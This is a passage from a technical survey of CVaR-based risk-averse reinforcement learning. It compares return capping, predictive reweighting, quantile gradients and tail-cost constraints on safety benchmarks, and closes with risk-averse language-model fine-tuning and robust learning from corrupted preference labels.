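Without discounting, this equals the reward of Muni and colleagues. The budget before step t is bₜ = C − Rₜ₋₁, so min(Rₜ₋₁, C) = C − (bₜ)⁺ and min(Rₜ, C) = C − (bₜ − rₜ)⁺. Subtracting the first from the second gives (bₜ)⁺ − (bₜ − rₜ)⁺.

With discounting, the two rewards differ. Mead and colleagues sum the original rewards without discounting but train with γ = 0.99. A capped reward earned at step 100 then counts 0.37 times as much as one earned at the start, so the agent favours early rewards even when they do not affect the capped total. An exact version would use the discounted total for Rₜ and divide each change by γᵗ, which again gives the reward of Muni and colleagues.

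### What happens when the cap is wrong

Muni and colleagues solve the inner problem for every threshold on the grid and then choose the best, whereas Mead and colleagues adjust a single cap during training. After each batch of episodes, they move the cap part of the way towards the VaR of that batch:

C ← C + η(VaR − C).

The fraction η was between 0.2 and 0.8 in their experiments. A lower value makes the cap less sensitive to noise in small batches.

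Mead and colleagues also set a floor for the cap, because using the current policy's VaR as the cap can lead to the plateau described earlier. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe floor, since it cannot exceed the best CVaR, which cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy. They suggest starting from a policy that does nothing and setting the floor slightly above its CVaR, so that better episodes earn more.

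Raising the floor slightly is not always enough. In the two-stage example, always taking a₂ has a CVaR of 0.5. With a floor of 0.6, a₂ is still the better action after a first reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing new. The floor has to exceed 2/3 before the gamble becomes worthwhile.

If the agent solves the inner problem perfectly, a cap δ too low lowers CVaR by at most δ, as with a grid of thresholds, but a cap δ too high can lower it by up to δ(1/α − 1). At α = 0.05, a cap 1 point too high can therefore lower CVaR by 19 points. In the extreme case, where the cap is above every return, the agent maximises the mean.

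In practice, the cap also affects which policy the agent finds. Mead and colleagues tried three minimum values for the cap on each task: the VaR of the best CVaR policy, the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, and a low value based on a very cautious or random policy.

| Task | α | Best policy's VaR | Risk-neutral CVaR | Low floor | Effect of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | 16 | −16 | 0 | moderate, and the best policy's VaR worked best |
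| Route planning for a car | 0.05 | 27 | 6 | −256 | very small |
| Maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | −3.7 | −54 | −151 | large, and the best policy's VaR worked badly |
| Maze, discrete positions | 0.2 | −4 | −40 | −90 | large, and the best policy's VaR worked badly |
| Lunar lander | 0.2 | 270 | 200 | −128 | the low floor did not work reliably |

In the mazes, the theoretically correct cap led the agent to the short route past the guard. Mead and colleagues think this happened because the safe route is about twice as long and therefore harder to discover. If the cap starts low and rises as the policy improves, any successful route initially earns the full reward, whatever its length, so the agent has less reason to settle on the short one. This is consistent with the exactness result, which identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that training will find it.

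The low floor did not work reliably on the lunar lander, however. For their comparisons with other methods, Mead and colleagues instead set the floor to the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy. Training that policy beforehand took 400,000 extra steps. A designer may therefore have to try several floors, using up some of the data that capping saves.

### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad episode

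Another approach keeps the original rewards but gives more weight to those that probably belong to a bad episode. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) trains a separate predictor for these weights and passes the weighted terms to a risk-neutral policy gradient. The paper uses costs, but *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes the method in terms of rewards. In that version, the predictor estimates the probability that the return will end at or below the VaR, given the state and the rewards so far.

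The idea follows from the definition of CVaR. For continuous returns with VaR q,

CVaR = (1/α) E[G if G ≤ q, and 0 otherwise] = (1/α) Σₜ E[wₜrₜ],

where wₜ is the probability of ending in the tail, given everything known after step t. Replacing the yes-or-no outcome with its probability does not change the average, and it lets the agent learn from episodes that were going badly but recovered.

The predicted probability of ending in the tail must take the current reward into account. In a one-step episode, this probability is α before the reward arrives, so weighting the reward by it and dividing by α gives the ordinary mean rather than the tail mean.

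Even with perfect predictions, the weighted rewards are not enough to choose between actions, because an action can also change the probability of ending in the tail. In the two-stage example with a threshold of 1.5 and a first reward of 0, the tail consists of returns strictly below 1.5.

| Action | Probability of ending in the tail | Expected weighted reward | Budget × probability | Difference |
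|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (gamble) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| a₂ (sure 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The weighted reward alone favours a₂, because it includes the 0.5 earned in a bad episode but not the 1.5 that would avoid one. Subtracting the budget times the probability of ending in the tail gives minus the expected shortfall, which correctly favours a₁. Omitting this term is the same mistake as omitting q from the direct gradient.

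Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-learning*, extend the idea to an algorithm that learns action values. According to Muni and colleagues, it uses two functions, a tail value and a tail probability. Without discounting, two such functions can be defined by

P(s, b, a) = E[P(s′, b − r)]

U(s, b, a) = E[r P(s′, b − r) + U(s′, b − r)].

P is the probability that the episode ends in the tail, and U is the expected future reward, with episodes that end outside the tail counted as zero. At the end of the episode, U is 0, and P is 1 if any budget is left and 0 otherwise. The best action maximises U − bP, where b is the remaining budget. This quantity is minus the expected shortfall, so a method based on P and U solves the inner problem exactly.

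Kim and Min derive a Bellman optimality equation and a policy improvement theorem for their tail value, which they say resolve inconsistencies in earlier work. Their algorithm learns from all episodes, but Muni and colleagues note that it has to learn two functions instead of one and applies only to episodes of finite length.

### Learning from quantiles

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* keeps the rewards unchanged and supplements the direct gradient with information from quantiles of the return. CVaR is the average of these quantiles, the VaRs, at all levels from 0 to α, so improving them also improves CVaR. In the earlier list of ten returns, VaR is −40 for levels up to 0.1 and −10 from there to 0.2, so CVaR at level 0.2 is again −25.

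Quantiles have an advantage because their best values obey a nested equation, which Hau and colleagues derived in 2025:

q(s, β, a) = VaR_β[ r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ].

Here q(s, β, a) is the highest β-quantile the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The quantile at a random level is a sample from the distribution, so the equation gives the quantiles in one state in terms of those in the next.

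An agent cannot simply average these best quantiles to get the best CVaR, because each may require a different policy. In the two-stage example, the highest possible VaR is 0.5 for levels below 1/8 and 1.5 for levels between 1/8 and 1/4. The average up to α = 0.25 is 1, but no policy has a CVaR above 0.75. The paper avoids this error by averaging the quantiles of a single policy. It maximises

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (average VaR over levels from 0 to α).

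The two terms are equal for any policy, so the weight ω does not change the objective. It only determines how much the algorithm relies on each gradient estimator.

For the second term, the algorithm learns the quantiles v(s, β) of the current policy. After each step, it compares r + γv(s′, u) with v(s, β). If the result is higher, the estimate rises by β times a small step size, and if it is lower, the estimate falls by 1 − β times that step size. At β = 0.1, these movements balance when 10 per cent of results fall below the estimate. Every step of every episode contributes, including steps from successful episodes, which the direct gradient does not use.

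The policy update uses the same comparison, so an action becomes more likely if it tends to keep the return above the relevant quantile. To find that quantile, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a starting level β between 0 and α, and set the target return to v(s₀, β).
2. After each reward, subtract it from the target and divide by γ.
3. Set β to the lowest level at which the quantile in the new state reaches the target.

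The target in step 2 changes in the same way as the budget, and step 3 converts it into a risk level β. For example, if the remaining return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, a target of 4 corresponds to β = 0.4. If an earlier reward had been 3 points higher, the target would be 1 and β would be 0.1.

However, the policy's only input is the original state. The target and the risk level affect only the size and direction of its updates. The reason given in the paper is that a policy that follows the risk level also needs accurate quantiles when it acts, and these are difficult to obtain with neural networks. The method therefore cannot learn a policy that depends on the first reward in the two-stage example, where the best Markov policy has a CVaR of 0.5.

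The paper proves that the best Markov policy for VaR is a maximum of the quantile objective when the algorithm already has that policy's quantiles. It is not known whether training reaches that policy from an arbitrary starting point. The paper suggests lowering ω to zero over time, so that training ends with the direct gradient and its convergence guarantee. That guarantee covers only local optima, so the quantile term may help the agent find a better one but cannot ensure it.

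### Other ways of discounting

When these methods discount rewards, they all use a constant factor γ, so a one-step delay always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often mind a delay now more than the same delay later. Hyperbolic discounting models this by giving step t a weight such as dₜ = 1/(1 + t), which falls by half from step 0 to step 1 but by only about a tenth from step 9 to step 10.

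Moghimi and colleagues show that the budget method still works if the agent divides the remaining budget by dₜ₊₁/dₜ instead of γ. The reward of Muni and colleagues, (bₜ)⁺ − (bₜ − rₜ)⁺, also works with this change. Its sum, weighted by dₜ, still telescopes to (b)⁺ − (b − G)⁺ because each step's second term cancels the next step's first.

The contraction argument does not apply here because the ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ approaches 1, so later updates barely shrink the error. Moghimi and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of an episode of known length. The policy must also depend on time, because the best action for a given state and budget can change during the episode. For infinite episodes, they approximate the solution with a policy that follows the chosen preferences up to a planning horizon and then becomes risk-neutral, with ordinary discounting. The argument relies on smooth utility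 functions, but the utility behind CVaR has a kink at the threshold.

The choice of discounting can change the best policy as much as the degree of caution does. In one example, an agent chooses among six targets with different delays and risks. The agent is either risk-neutral or has one of two levels of entropic risk aversion, and it discounts either with γ = 0.8 or hyperbolically. Each of the six combinations favours a different target. Changing from γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents a more distant one.

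## Up to 2026: comparisons on safety-relevant tasks

Proofs and toy problems do not establish which method works best when a neural network has to learn to avoid a hazard. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that run several CVaR methods on the same task. Mead and colleagues and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* both report such comparisons as learning curves, without a table of final CVaR values, so it is easier to tell which methods learned the safe behaviour than how much their results differed.

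### Return capping against learning from the tail

Return capping replaces every return above a cap with the cap and then runs PPO. Mead and colleagues compare it with ordinary PPO, the direct CVaR gradient, and CVaR-PPO, which updates both the policy and the value function using only the worst fraction α of episodes.

Unlike the direct gradient, CVaR-PPO can assign credit to individual actions, but it does not follow the exact gradient of CVaR. It subtracts a value function that learns the average return in the tail, while the exact gradient requires subtracting the VaR. In the earlier example of normally distributed returns at α = 0.5, subtracting the tail average gives an expected update of about 0.36 instead of 1, which is in the right direction but too small.

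Each of the five tasks contains a tempting risk:

- **Betting game.** The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, winning each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time gains 1,008 tokens with probability 0.26 and otherwise loses all 16.
- **Route planning.** A car crosses a road network. A stretch of highway usually costs 1 or 2 points but costs 18 points 30 per cent of the time, while a lane always costs 7 or 8.
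- **Continuous maze.** The short path sometimes meets a guard, as in the maze of Greenberg and colleagues.
- **Discrete maze.** The short path takes 6 steps and crosses a zone that adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. The safe path takes 14 steps.
- **Lunar lander.** Landing on the right earns 70 extra points on average, with a standard deviation of 100. At α = 0.2 the noise lowers CVaR by about 140, so a cautious agent should land on the left.

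| Task | α | Direct CVaR gradient | CVaR-PPO | Return capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | bets nothing, CVaR near 0 | lower CVaR than return capping | highest CVaR |
| Route planning | 0.05 | learns much more slowly | matches return capping in six of eight runs, never reaches the goal in two | learns quickly |
| Continuous maze | 0.05 | never reaches the goal | of six runs, two take the safe path, one takes the short path and three never reach the goal | takes the safe path in all six runs |
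| Discrete maze | 0.2 | not discussed in the text | takes the safe path | takes the safe path after about half as many steps |
| Lunar lander | 0.2 | finds no successful policy | lands on the left, but very cautiously | lands on the left without excessive caution |

Mead and colleagues made the continuous maze harder than Greenberg and colleagues' version by removing the limit on the total penalty for steps and letting episodes run for up to 161 steps. The short path now scores better than wandering even on CVaR, so a risk-averse algorithm can get stuck on it.

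Training for return capping ranged from 100,000 steps in the discrete maze to 1.5 million on the lander. The baselines sometimes had more data, as in the discrete maze, where both tail-based methods had 200,000 steps. The plots show CVaR against the number of steps, so readers can compare the methods at equal amounts of data. Mead and colleagues left the two failed CVaR-PPO runs out of their main route-planning plot and included them in an appendix. This omission favours CVaR-PPO.

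Tuning was less even, since all the methods shared a learning rate of 0.001 but the cap's floor and how fast it moved varied by task. For the lander, Mead and colleagues include a curve that counts the extra steps needed to set the floor.

They also tested the policy mixture of Luo and colleagues on the lander, where it converged to the risk-neutral behaviour. But they built the mixture from a risk-neutral policy trained in advance, a known weakness of the method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

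### Five CVaR methods on three tasks

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* compares its method, which adds a learning signal from the quantiles of the return, with four others. All five update the policy every 20 episodes, and each curve averages ten runs.

The maze, at α = 0.1, again has a noisy square on the shortest path. On the lunar lander, at α = 0.2, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 but no bonus. In the third task, also at α = 0.2, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 300 steps and earns 1 point per step. Moving more than 0.01 units to the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 at every step.

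| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct CVaR gradient | learns no reasonable policy | learns slowly | learns slowly, but reliably avoids the noise |
| Predictive reweighting | improves at first, then fails | learns no reasonable policy | high return, but does not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | high return, but only some runs take the safe path | high return, but does not reliably land on the left | high return, but does not reliably avoid the noise |
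| Policy mixing | not tested | slightly better than the direct gradient | faster than the direct gradient, slower than the others |
| Quantile gradients | quickly learns the safe path | lands on the left almost every time, with the highest CVaR | high return, and avoids the noise |

The quantile method is the only one that succeeds on all three tasks. However, the small batches put the direct gradient at a disadvantage, because at α = 0.1 only two of the 20 episodes in each batch are in the tail, and only one of them has a nonzero weight. Larger batches might not have helped in the maze, since Luo and colleagues had seen the same failure with 50 episodes per update.

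The paper attributes the failure of predictive reweighting to its predictor, which may be hard for a neural network to learn. The weighted reward may also contribute, because without a correction term it can favour the wrong action even when the predictions are perfect.

The lander and the pendulum are also easier tests of caution than they look, because the noise has a mean of zero and an agent gives up no expected return by avoiding it. Mead and colleagues added their 70-point bonus for this reason. In the maze, caution does lower the expected return, because the safe path is longer.

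### Why return capping did worse in the second comparison

Return capping took the safe path in all runs of one maze experiment but only some runs of the other, probably because the 2026 paper set the cap to the VaR of the best policy. That value had worked badly in the mazes of Mead and colleagues, who used a much lower starting cap.

On the pendulum, the cap was probably too low. A policy that stays upright and out of the noise returns 300, but the search covered only caps from 230 to 290 and selected 230. The agent can therefore lose 70 points without falling below the cap. It could spend a dozen steps in the noise and fall below the cap in only about 2 per cent of episodes, so it has little incentive to avoid the noise completely.

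To compare the methods fairly, the paper used the same batch size for all of them, removed PPO's clipping from return capping, and chose every method's learning rate from the same list. But it also chose a separate schedule for the quantile term on each task, which gave its own method some extra tuning.

### Did the policies see a budget?

All the policies in the 2026 comparison were Markov policies, but it is unclear whether they received their past rewards as input, except in the betting game, where the number of tokens reveals them. Mead and colleagues include the rewards so far in the state in their main text, but their appendix lists only the car's position for route planning and the agent's position for the mazes, and refers to the standard observations for the lander.

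Most of the tasks would not reveal the difference. In the discrete maze and on the lander, the agent commits to the safe or risky option before it receives the random reward. Route planning is a better test, because an agent that has already lost time on one road may have reason to choose the next road differently.

None of these experiments compares the same algorithm trained with and without the budget on a long task with a neural network. Bisi and colleagues' robots had access to their past rewards, but that study did not run this comparison for CVaR either. The results show that feedback from every episode helps, but not how much a policy gains in practice from remembering its past rewards.

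### Reweighting episodes by rank

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, keep all the episodes but give more weight to the bad ones. Their method ranks the N episodes of a batch from worst to best and multiplies the update from the episode in position i by

w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N),

where w′ is the slope of a weighting function. A constant slope gives the ordinary mean. A slope of 1/α up to α and zero afterwards gives CVaR. A "pessimistic" function has a slope that falls gradually, so successful episodes still count a little. The method then uses a clipped update similar to PPO's, and the policy sees only the ordinary state.

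The derivation drops all terms that pair one episode's return with another episode's actions, assuming that they average to zero. They generally do not, because changing one episode's return can change the ranks of the others. With CVaR weights, the simplified formula multiplies by the return G instead of G minus the VaR, which is the error Tamar and colleagues had warned about. The full algorithm subtracts a learned value from the return, which can reduce the error but does not necessarily remove it.

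The experiments cover six environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move between randomly placed obstacles. Safety Gym records each adverse event as a cost, separate from the task reward.

- **Without a cost constraint**, pessimistic weights reduced the cost and increased the total reward.
- **With a constraint**, they gave higher task rewards than risk-neutral methods at the same permitted cost.

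The increase in total reward must have come from better training of the pessimistic agents, not from the objective itself, since no policy has a higher mean than the best risk-neutral one. Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to better exploration and a constant focus on the situations the agent handles badly.

The constraint in these experiments applies to the average cost. An agent can satisfy it and still have a few very costly episodes.

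### Limiting the tail of a safety cost

Other methods use CVaR as a constraint, as Chow and colleagues did. The agent maximises its expected task reward while keeping the average safety cost of its worst episodes below a limit.

This can give a different answer from maximising the CVaR of the reward. Suppose a delivery robot spends 40 steps in a danger zone in one episode out of ten and earns 60 points in that episode. In the others it stays out of the zone and earns 10. If each dangerous step deducts 1 point, the dangerous episodes return 20 and the safe ones 10. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 10, and the dangerous episodes count as the best. A limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes would rule this policy out, because that average is 40. However, a robot that never moves would satisfy the limit without making any deliveries.

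*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes two direct approaches to this problem. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) learns the distribution of the accumulated cost, either as a normal distribution or through its quantiles, and uses an adjustable penalty to keep the CVaR within the limit. Trust-region methods approximate how each policy update would change the CVaR of an episode's cost.

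A learned cost distribution usually describes the future discounted cost from the current state. It does not include costs the agent has already incurred, so its CVaR can differ from the CVaR of the whole episode's cost.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared a method with an enlarged state to WCSAC in Safety Gym, with a CVaR constraint on cost. This is close to the comparison needed to evaluate the reduction. But the paper ran WCSAC at a risk level of 0.9, which it describes as almost risk-neutral, so the experiment is a weak test of protection against the worst few per cent of outcomes.

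Even papers on methods designed to reduce tail risk do not always report tail results. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses CVaR both to estimate cost and to adjust the penalty. Its algorithm had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and its cost in the velocity tasks was 19 to 63 per cent below leading baselines. According to Tetteh and Fleming, however, these results are mean costs per episode.

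### What the worst tenth of episodes looks like

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs directly by running policies trained with five standard algorithms, all of which constrain the average cost, for 100 new episodes each. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and CVaR at α = 0.1 was the average cost of the ten worst episodes. The table shows the results for PointGoal1, a navigation task with hazards, averaged over three or four training runs.

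| Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the cost limit on average, and its worst episodes still had costs more than five times the limit. On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 10 and 18 times the limit. Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of the tail, and one of the results on the harder tasks comes from a single training run, but violations this large are unlikely to be sampling noise.

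They then tried stricter methods in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, including a learned model of which states are safe, penalties that respond to the tail, and a quantile model of future cost. On PointGoal1, none of the 17 policies with standardised measurements met the tail limit. Stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

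One weakness of the set-up is that the penalty that responds to the tail estimates CVaR from only the ten most recent training episodes, so at α = 0.1 the estimate is the cost of the single worst episode.

Another of these methods did give the policy a kind of budget by adding the remaining share of the cost limit to the state, as in an earlier algorithm, Sauté RL. Once the agent exceeded the limit, a penalty replaced its task reward at every step. This resembles the augmented problem but has a different objective. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has exceeded the limit stays above it. If the penalty is constant, further costs do not change the agent's reward, although they raise the CVaR. An exact reduction would penalise each additional unit of cost beyond the threshold. The failure of this method is therefore not evidence against the reduction.

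Results were more encouraging for simulated walking and running robots, where the cost counts the steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst tails, several methods met the tail limit while keeping a high return, including OQ-SAC, which combines a CVaR penalty with deliberate exploration. Versions of OQ-SAC without the penalty or without the exploration also succeeded. Ordinary average-cost methods succeeded too when trained with a lower limit, so a safety margin in a risk-neutral constraint was enough on these tasks.

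Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In their navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned very little. Their explanation is plausible, but it partly restates the result, because if the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least 91 episodes must each have a cost of at most 25. It also does not show whether a good safe policy was impossible or just hard to find.

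### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a policy-gradient algorithm trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. This training usually maximises the average reward, so a model can score well and still occasionally produce something toxic.

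*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a CVaR objective to GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to reduce rare toxic or negative responses. It follows the direct approach of Tamar et al. and Greenberg et al. The paper reports that, on three text-generation tasks, the models handled toxic and negative prompts more cautiously and also outperformed ordinary RLHF over all prompts. As with the rank-based method, a better average on the same reward would mean that the risk-neutral baseline had not reached its optimum.

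*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead optimises CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which introduces a threshold. Such a method needs less extra memory for a language model than for a robot controller, because a language model's state is the entire text so far and already contains the history. If the reward model scores only the finished response, the budget also stays at its starting value until the last word. For a fixed threshold, the final shortfall is then an ordinary reward for the whole text, so a standard policy-gradient algorithm can optimise it without a separate budget input.

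However, the threshold applies to all prompts together. If hostile prompts produce most of the low scores, they make up most of the tail, and the model gets little training signal from rare failures on ordinary prompts.

Errors in the human feedback also matter most at low scores. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies corrupted feedback in a finite-horizon MDP rather than a language model. After each episode, the learner receives one label comparing that episode with a fixed reference episode, and an attacker can flip up to C of these labels over K episodes.

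The learner never observes a numerical reward, so it cannot compute the usual budget. Instead, it estimates the rewards from the comparisons and subtracts those estimates from its threshold. The policy takes the state and this estimated budget as input, so this is a full augmented-state method, but it plans explicitly rather than using policy gradients.

To limit the damage from false labels, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons involving features it knows little about, because a single label can shift those estimates the most. It fixes each weight before the label arrives. With known transition probabilities, the main terms of the regret bound, without logarithms, are

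(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features and κ describes how clearly the comparisons reflect differences in reward. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 but the second, which comes from the false labels, by 20. The reason is that CVaR can multiply the weight of a single bad episode by up to 1/α, and the attacker can concentrate the errors there.

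Ni and Lai tested four kinds of attack, with known and unknown transition probabilities. Their weighted method consistently had lower total regret than the same robust method without the weights.
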